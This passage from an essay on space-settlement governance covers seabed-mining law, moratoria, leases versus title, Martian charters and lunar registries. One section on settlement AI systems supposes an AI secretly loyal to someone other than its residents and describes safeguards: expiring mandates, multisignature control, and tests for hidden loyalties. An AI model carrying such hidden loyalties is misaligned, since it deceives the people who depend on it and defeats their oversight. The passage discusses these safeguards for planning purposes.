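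Meanwhile, a foreign company has gained access to reserved sites, as happened with Tonga's orbital slots. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, obtained exploration rights in areas the ISA had kept for developing countries. It did so through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, which had a right to the seabed but no means of mining it.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the seabed in international waters without going through the ISA. The Metals Company applied within days through an American subsidiary. The order relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress passed as an interim measure until the United States joined a treaty. Like the 2015 law on space resources, the act gives companies rights to what they extract while disclaiming sovereignty over the place. The act is now 46 years old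 and may be used to authorize the first deep-seabed mine.

The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration license and mining permit by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A second company cleared an early stage of the process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). Conservation groups have sued over the first application, arguing that regulators kept relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). American courts can at least slow such plans. In November, a federal court ruled that regulators had broken the Endangered Species Act in promoting seabed mining in the Pacific (Common Dreams, *After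 First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US*, 2026).

Whether any of this breaks international law depends on an argument much like the one about lunar ice. The United States treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, open to any country that has not agreed otherwise. The ISA's supporters reply that the common-heritage principle has become customary law and binds everyone. The convention also bars its roughly 170 parties from recognizing rights to minerals acquired outside the system. A company might therefore mine nodules legally under American law but struggle to find a smelter or a buyer abroad. A lunar base that used ice on the spot would not face this problem, because it would need neither.

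### Which kind of revision works

| Domain | Who can change the rules | Next opening | Main change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits and frequencies | ITU conferences, usually by consensus | 2027, then every three or four years | Reserved capacity (1988), deployment deadlines (2019) |
| Antarctica | The consultative parties, by unanimity | Any time; from 2048 one country can force a review of the protocol | Mining ban (1991) |
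| Deep seabed | The ISA's council by consensus, then three-quarters of member states | Any time, with nothing scheduled | Rewrite in favor of industrial states (1994) |

Regular meetings have a better record of revising rules than special ones. A government that calls a review conference has to declare its dissatisfaction and persuade others to reopen a bargain, which may be why nobody used the Antarctic option and the Moon Agreement's review in 1994 changed nothing. An ITU conference meets whether or not anyone has a complaint. Its members also need one another's cooperation every day, since a country that left would still suffer interference. A lunar mining treaty might lack that incentive to cooperate, except where operators shared frequencies or landing routes.

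The date from which the review period is counted also matters. The seabed negotiators counted from the start of mining so that the conference would have experience to judge, but the first miners could build a lot before the review. Under the same clause, a lunar mine that opened in 2032 would face a review in 2047, and a majority could not override the objectors until 2052. Setting a calendar date avoids this problem, but the review may come before anyone knows what needs changing.

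What happens when members cannot agree may matter more than either. Deadlock protects Antarctica because the mining ban stays in place, but in orbit it protects whoever filed first, because existing filings stay in place. Even a treaty that forces a decision can end up with less opportunity for revision. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

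Freezing territorial claims works best when nobody needs to own anything. Scientists can share Antarctica without settling who owns it, but a mining company wants to know that nobody else will dig up its deposit. A freeze would at least be easier to start on the Moon, because no government has a claim there to protect. A rule like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty could prevent years of occupation from counting as evidence of a right to stay.

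The deep seabed is the least encouraging precedent for binding a leading space power. Countries with the most to lose have a reason never to join a treaty if its review can override their objections, but a review without that power leaves the early users in control. In 1994 the other governments gave up the majority's power to rewrite the mining rules, largely to bring in the United States. The United States still stayed out, and it is now preparing to license seabed mines on its own.

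## Proposals for keeping space settlement open to revision

A country that stays outside a treaty can undo much of what the members agreed, as the United States may soon do on the deep seabed. Any plan for keeping space settlement open to revision has to account for this. The plans can be compared by what they would keep changeable, who could change it, who would enforce that, and what would happen if one major power refused to take part.

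### Waiting before taking resources

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill suggests that governments limit how much anyone can take from space until people know more about how to divide it. They could ban ownership of some resources, require other countries' approval for large claims, or rely on looser norms. An "if-then" agreement could delay the limits until some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

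Governments might sign such an agreement fairly readily, since its limits wouldn't apply at first. But they would need to define the trigger carefully. One percent of the world economy is now a little over $1 trillion. *Space governance*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that the private space industry could be worth more than $1 trillion by 2040. Much of that industry is satellites serving people on Earth, so a trigger that counted them might take effect before anyone had mined much in space. A trigger that counted only mining and manufacturing might come too late. An industry needs fewer than seven doublings to grow from 1% of Earth's economy to 100%. If it doubled every month, governments would have less than seven months to make the limits work.

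MacAskill also proposes that any new space law include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. He expects little resistance, and 80,000 Hours similarly argues that governments care so little about gains in the distant future that they might give them up to appear cooperative. But governments may care much more once the ships are ready, and, as Haqq-Misra points out, a state bound by a treaty can obey it, withdraw from it or ignore it. The clause would still help a little, because a government that wanted to launch without agreement would have to break a rule openly.

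Toby Ord's *The Precipice* proposes a more ambitious plan. Once humanity had made itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, it would begin a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future is worth having before it did anything irreversible. Humanity could still build a research base on the Moon during this period, but it would probably have to wait to launch self-copying probes to other stars. Someone would have to enforce the wait and decide when to end it, which raises Robin Hanson's worry that a power strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in could also cause one.

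Scientists have made a more limited proposal for the Moon. In November 2026, researchers called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation because they feared irreversible damage to the lunar environment (Pultarova, 2026, *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*). Earlier, in July, a panel at a Royal Astronomical Society meeting discussed whether to reserve the far side for science (*NAM 2026 Debate*, 2026). A practical reason to decide soon is that missions become far harder to change once people have invested in the hardware, according to the researcher Krolikowski in BBC Science Focus' *Secrets of our Moon could be lost forever*.

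A moratorium would leave later generations both the ice and the choice of how to use it, but only if every operator observed it. Negotiators would also have to define industrial use. A base that melts ice for its crew might count as research, even if the same machines could later supply a fuel plant.

#### The one-eighth limit

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose a lasting limit instead of a pause. People would develop no more than one-eighth of the solar system and leave the rest as wilderness. The share open to development would still be vast. An eighth of the asteroid belt's iron alone would exceed Earth's known iron ore reserves over a million times.

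The case for stopping at an eighth is that continued growth would quickly use up the rest. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years. After 400 years, or 20 doublings, it would be about a million times its original size, and on Elvis and Milligan's assumptions it would have reached the one-eighth limit. Three more doublings would use up everything else, so people who reached the limit would have only about 60 years to stop the economy from growing.

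The warning period is always three doublings, so faster growth shortens it. People would have three years to stop self-copying machines that doubled their output every year, but only three months if output doubled every month.

A limit on the total also encourages people to rush unless each has a guaranteed share of it. Before 1995, regulators capped the total catch in Alaska's halibut fishery but let boats compete for it, and the season shrank to a few days a year. In space, the fastest operator could take the entire eighth, and the rule would then bar everyone else from the remaining seven-eighths.

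Elvis and Milligan are open to negotiating the limit. According to Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, the residents of a populous Mars might use more than an eighth of its surface if others protected more of the asteroid belt. No existing authority could approve such a trade or stop someone from exceeding the limit.

Some places would run short much sooner. In *No cities on the moon*, Elvis (2026) warns that even a small lunar city would run out of water in about a decade. At that rate, an eighth of the water would last about 15 months.

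### Laws and rights that expire

MacAskill also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years" because the earth belongs to the living. Georgia's trustees governed under a charter with a 21-year limit. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

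The term could also depend on how much computation people and AI systems have done, because AI might bring decades of change in a few years. Suppose a law expires after 20 years' worth of computation at today's rate. If that rate doubles every year, the law will last only about four years.

In his 1790 reply to Jefferson, Madison identified the main difficulty with laws that expire. Most property rights depend on laws, so if the laws lapsed, those rights would lapse too. He expected violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property and people who wanted a new one. A lunar property law that expired could have the same effect, with every operator rushing to occupy the best sites as soon as it lapsed. The law would need to specify what happens if nobody agrees on a replacement.

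Letting each right expire separately may be easier. The researcher Rebecca Lowe proposed this for the Moon in a 2022 report, summarized in the Adam Smith Institute's *Privatize space to boost discovery and alleviate poverty*. People would compete for temporary plots by offering rent, and would get some of it back for improving the land or meeting urgent human needs. In a later article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024), Lowe adds that holders would keep all the profit from permitted uses, while their rent would go into a fund that helped more people compete. Holders could not pass their plots down through generations, according to the Financial Times' *Lunar property rights*.

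Lowe's plan would keep ownership of every plot open to change, but someone would have to grant the plots and collect the rent. She expects nations would probably acquire or receive the land first, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids, so the plan would need a new agreement. A country that refused to join could let its companies occupy plots without paying. Rent also stays fair only if several bidders can reach the same plot. If one company owned the only affordable lander, it could win the best sites for almost nothing.

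### A 30-year lease or permanent title

Investors will put less money into a mine if they might lose it. Suppose a lunar ice mine costs $10 billion and then earns $500 million a year after running costs, so it repays its cost in 20 years. A 30-year lease would give the company ten more years of earnings, or $5 billion, before it had to give up the site. With permanent title, it could keep earning for as long as the ice lasted.

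Investors value money they receive in 40 years less than money they receive now, which they could invest elsewhere. The table shows what all the mine's future earnings would be worth to them on the day it opened. It assumes that the ice never runs out, which favors permanent title.

| Yearly return investors require | Value with a 30-year lease | Value with permanent title | Share of the value the lease keeps |
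|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $9.8 billion | $16.7 billion | 59% |
| 5% | $7.7 billion | $10.0 billion | 77% |
| 10% | $4.7 billion | $5.0 billion | 94% |

The mine is worth building only if its value is at least $10 billion. With permanent title, investors would build it if they accepted a return of 5% a year, but with the lease they would have to accept about 2.8%. The lease could therefore prevent the mine from being built, even though it lasts ten years longer than the mine takes to repay its cost.

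But investors in something as risky as a lunar mine would probably want at least a 10% annual return, so they would not build this one even with permanent title. A mine that earned $1.2 billion a year would be worth $11.3 billion with the lease and $12 billion with title, so they might build it either way. The lease mainly rules out mines that would barely be worth building with permanent title.

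Later residents have more at stake. At a 5% discount rate, giving up all earnings after the 30th year costs the investors $2.3 billion at the start. If the investors had permanent title instead, residents who wanted the site back in year 30 would have to pay about $10 billion, which is what $2.3 billion grows to over 30 years at 5% interest. The lease puts the cost on investors when they can still decline the deal, whereas permanent title puts it on people who had no part in the deal, as happened on Prince Edward Island.

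A company would not buy a new drill that takes six years to pay for itself if its lease could end before then. The authority granting the lease could avoid this by making the next holder buy the equipment at a fair price. It would also have to let others compete for the renewal, because a lease that always renews is effectively permanent title. SLSA's *Lunar Landowners* raises the same problem with the "temporary" safety zones in the Artemis Accords.

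### The case for firm title

In *Space Squatters Will Open the Final Frontier*, Zitelmann (2026) argues that nobody will settle space without private property. If SpaceX started building settlements on Mars, he would let it own an area about the size of Singapore, or 0.0005% of the planet. The company could put the land into an investment trust and sell shares to pay for its flights. Future colonists might get shares or land on better terms if they agreed to stay for several years.

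Zitelmann compares this with squatters in the American West, who farmed land first and obtained legal title later. In *What history can teach us about the future of property rights* (2026), he also blames the lack of property rights for some of the slow progress in space since the race to the Moon. The Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* adds that a real town needs mortgages, land sales and investment that can outlast its founder's fortune.

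Anyone worried about lock-in has a reason to favor home ownership, because a company or council would find it harder to threaten owners with eviction. A settlement could therefore give residents lasting rights to their homes and companies temporary rights to its mines.

Zitelmann's own plan would do less for residents. He expects most buyers of Martian land shares to stay on Earth and hope the price rises, which would make them much more like Prince Edward Island's absentee landlords than like squatters. Limiting a claim to 0.0005% of a planet is also little protection if the claim includes the only good ice nearby. On the Moon, an area the size of Singapore could contain all of Shackleton crater and its sunlit rim.

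Investors need certainty, but a lease can provide much of it. A government could promise not to shorten a 30-year lease or change its terms. Investors might prefer such a lease to permanent title if they expected a later government to tax permanently owned property heavily or take it away.

### Charters that residents can change

Haqq-Misra (2024), in *A Model for Economic Freedom on Mars*, proposes giving Martians sole power to revise their property regime by making Mars independent before the first settlers arrive. Settlers would give up their citizenship on Earth. People on Earth could not own Martian land, trade with Mars or interfere in its politics. They would need Martian permission to do research there, and anything they sent to Mars would become a gift.

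These rules would prevent a founding company from becoming a permanent landlord, but they would also remove its reason to pay for the settlement. Haqq-Misra accepts that the plan is idealistic and would need a generous benefactor. He thinks the economies of Earth and Mars are much more likely to stay connected. Even a benefactor who asked for nothing in return could influence Martian politics by threatening to stop sending gifts.

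Gangale's *The Charter of the United Martian States* (August 2026) proposes a loose union of self-governing cities. Voters could propose laws, hold referendums and remove the union's chief official, the Consul. Any city could leave the union at any time. Changing the charter would require three-quarters of the popular vote, and no vote could change its protections for secession, the cities' autonomy and individual rights, or its limit on the size of the union's guard.

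Gangale's core would protect strongly against a tyrannical union but only weakly against a tyrannical city. Each city would have absolute control over its labor relations and resources, so a company that owned a city could cite that permanent autonomy to keep the union from interfering with its treatment of workers. The guard would be limited to 0.2% of the population, or ten guards for 5,000 people, but this limit would mean little if those ten commanded a thousand armed robots that did not count toward it.

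A right to leave also depends on having somewhere to go. Haqq-Misra notes that a settlement for 100 people might be able to make enough air for 200 to 400, as a precaution against breakdowns. Neighboring settlements could use this spare capacity to take in people who wanted to leave, though this would reduce their safety margin.

Whole settlements might want to leave too. *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* (Zhu and Haqq-Misra, 2025) examines independence movements in Quebec and Catalonia and a campaign to move part of Oregon into Idaho. Quebec's voters narrowly rejected separation in 1995. In 2017 Spain's courts declared Catalonia's referendum illegal, and the Spanish government removed the Catalan government after it declared independence. A referendum settles little unless both sides have agreed beforehand to accept the result. On Mars, a disputed result would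 be especially dangerous if the side that rejected it also controlled the supply ships. Zhu and Haqq-Misra therefore want people to plan, before anyone settles Mars, how Martians will make decisions.

### Capturing the amendment procedure

A determined group can satisfy an amendment rule without winning over the people the rule is meant to protect. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's alliance won about 53% of the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution without other parties' votes. The next year it lawfully replaced the constitution and made later revision harder by putting many policies into laws that later parliaments could change only with a two-thirds majority.

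The owner of a space settlement could win a supermajority vote by choosing who moves there. Suppose a company wants to remove a limit on what it can charge for air, and the settlement's charter requires three-quarters of the vote. Of the 1,000 residents, 600 support the company and 400 oppose it. If the company brings in 600 loyal employees on six ships of 100 people each, it will have 1,200 of the 1,600 votes, exactly three-quarters, without changing anyone's mind.

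The town could make newcomers wait several years before voting, but it would then govern people who had no say, as Rhode Island did. Requiring two votes a few years apart might be fairer, because it would give opponents time to organize and newcomers time to learn how much they pay for air. Neither safeguard would help if the company also ran the computers that counted the votes.

Raising the threshold also has a drawback. If changes required 95% of the votes, the company could not remove the limit on its charges, but 6% of the residents could block a lower limit. A charter could instead make some changes harder than others, for example by requiring a larger majority to reduce residents' rights than to extend them.

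### Machines with expiring powers

After residents amend a settlement's charter, the AI systems running the settlement may still follow the old version. To prevent this, residents could give each system a mandate that expires. A system might have authority to set power prices and ration electricity for five years, after which residents would have to renew it. Only the system's discretion should expire, so that a late vote doesn't stop the air supply. Until residents renewed the mandate, the system could keep equipment running on fixed settings and refer other decisions to people.

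The system would also have to recognize a genuine change to its instructions. It could do this by checking for a *digital signature*, a code that only someone with a particular secret key can produce. To avoid trusting any one person, a settlement could give keys to seven people and program its machines to accept only changes signed by at least five of them.

Suppose a would-be dictator has a 10% chance of getting control of each of the seven keys, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least five is only about 0.02%. But if each holder has a 10% chance of losing their key, there is a 2.6% chance that at least three will be lost, leaving nobody able to change anything. If the machines required only three signatures, these two probabilities would swap. Requiring more signatures protects better against capture but makes it more likely that residents will be stuck with a mistake.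 These figures apply only if the keys are independent, which they would not be if one company supplied all seven holders with air.

Signatures would not help if the AI system were secretly loyal to someone else. To guard against AI-assisted coups on Earth, Forethought recommends testing systems for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and requiring AI to obey the law. A settlement could take the same precautions with the AI systems that control its air, power and doors.

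Self-copying machines need a limit on their numbers too. If every machine made two copies, the tenth generation would have about 1,000 machines and the thirtieth more than a billion. Designers could program the machines to stop after ten generations. But if the machines kept copying themselves elsewhere and one copy in a million lost its limit through an error, a population of a billion would include about 1,000 machines with no limit. A safer design would leave the machines unable to make some essential part, such as computer chips. Growth would then stop when the chips ran out, but the supplier would have great power over everyone who depended on the machines.

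### Probes that nobody can call back

80,000 Hours lists the rules for instructing automated spacecraft after they leave Earth as one of the questions people should start thinking about. A mistake would be hard to reverse once many self-copying probes were on their way.

A one-year head start could keep a fast probe ahead of a recall message, or a pursuer, for decades. If the probe carried only enough fuel to stop at its destination, it could not return, and the message could at most change what it did there. If the probe had already copied itself and sent the copies onward, people would have to reach every copy.

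Designers could instead make probes wait for permission to build. A probe traveling at 80% of the speed of light would take 12.5 years to reach a star 10 light-years away. People on Earth could deliberate for 2.5 years after the launch, and their permission would still arrive by the time the probe did. If they took longer, a rival's probe without such a rule might claim the star before the permission arrived. Haqq-Misra thinks communication delays may in any case force interstellar missions to make some decisions for themselves.

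As with a settlement's AI, anyone who can correct a probe can also take it over, but a probe that can't be updated keeps its faults permanently. Cryptographic signatures on updates can keep strangers out, but they can't stop a dictator who holds the keys lawfully or forces the keyholders to sign. Old probes would also check signatures using decades-old methods, and someone might have learned to forge those signatures by then.

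One compromise is for probes to accept only messages that restrict what they may do, such as orders to stop copying themselves. Someone who took over the channel could not give the probes new powers. They could still shut down machines that other people needed, so settlers would want life support that the channel could not control.

### A public record of lunar missions

Enforcing a limit on resources, or ending a safety zone on time, requires knowing what operators are doing. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to share the nature, location and results of their activities, but only as far as they find this feasible and practicable. The Lunar Ledger, a registry launched in 2025 by the nonprofit Open Lunar Foundation, is meant to provide more detail. According to the foundation's *The Moon*, the ledger's launch partners were Firefly, ispace, Astrolab and JAOPS, and it will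 let everyone see where an operator has drawn a perimeter and why.

The foundation draws on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. Their users had shared them for centuries without dividing them into private property or handing them to the state. The users agreed on boundaries and on how to make decisions, settle disputes and monitor one another. The registry would provide only a means of monitoring. Ostrom's villagers also lived side by side and needed one another's cooperation, whereas rival lunar operators might not.

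The foundation wants operators to agree on rules before anyone draws the first perimeter, which may leave them about two years. Mehta (2026) reports in *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* that Firefly has a $75 million contract to carry three or four hopping drones to lunar orbit for NASA in 2028. Each drone will land and photograph the surface. NASA will use the drones' final resting places to mark a perimeter for its Moon base, and this perimeter is to serve as a safety zone under the Artemis Accords.

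Firefly is both a launch partner in the registry and the company that will deliver NASA's markers. The registry would be more useful if Firefly recorded the perimeter in it, with a reason and an end date. But the registry is voluntary and could not force NASA or a Chinese operator to do the same. Publishing a perimeter might even strengthen it, if others came to treat the entry as a claim.

### If one power refuses

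A delay can benefit those least willing to follow the rules. If American companies stopped mining lunar ice and Chinese companies continued, China would get the best deposits and more experience using them. 80,000 Hours warns that serious delays may require more agreement among countries than is feasible.

MacAskill answers a similar objection to slowing AI development by arguing that rivals can check on each other and decide repeatedly whether to cooperate, so each can keep its promise for as long as the other does. He adds that a guaranteed 80% of a very large gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. The expected share is the same, but nobody risks getting nothing. This will persuade only governments that expect their rivals to honor the deal.

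The argument works better for lunar mines than for fast-growing industry. Governments could see a new mine from orbit and respond before it had taken much ice. But if self-copying machines doubled every month, a rival that cheated for a year might gain an irreversible lead. Governments therefore have a better chance of agreeing on limits while growth is slow, though they also feel less need for them then.

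Temporary rights can work better than a moratorium when a country refuses to take part. The United States could issue 30-year mining licenses to its own companies whatever China did. Those companies could mine at once, and if they needed a 10% annual return, the time limit would reduce a mine's value to them by only about 6%. A settlement could likewise adopt a good amendment rule without waiting for its rivals. These measures would keep a country's own share of the ice open to redistribution, though they would not stop another country from taking more.

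### What should be hard to change

Some rules should be hard to revise. Georgia's colonial settlers won the repeal of a ban on slavery, and the people enslaved as a result had no vote. A majority of settlers on Mars might similarly decide to stop supplying air to residents who could not pay. Germany's 1949 constitution puts some principles, including human dignity and democratic government, beyond amendment because the Nazis had used the previous constitution's emergency and lawmaking powers to destroy it.

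The rights people need to change everything else are the strongest candidates for this kind of protection. A resident who could lose her air, her vote or her passage home for opposing the company would have no real power to revise its rules. Mining leases and tax rates do not need the same protection, because residents who keep these rights can change the leases and rates later.

Even a guarantee of a basic right can contain a mistake, as when William Penn's permanent guarantee of religious liberty also excluded non-Christians from public office. A charter could reduce this risk by setting a minimum that later residents may raise but not lower. For example, it could guarantee air to everyone without fixing forever who may vote. MacAskill thinks we do not yet know what rights to give AI systems, and permanently defining who may vote would settle part of that question too soon.
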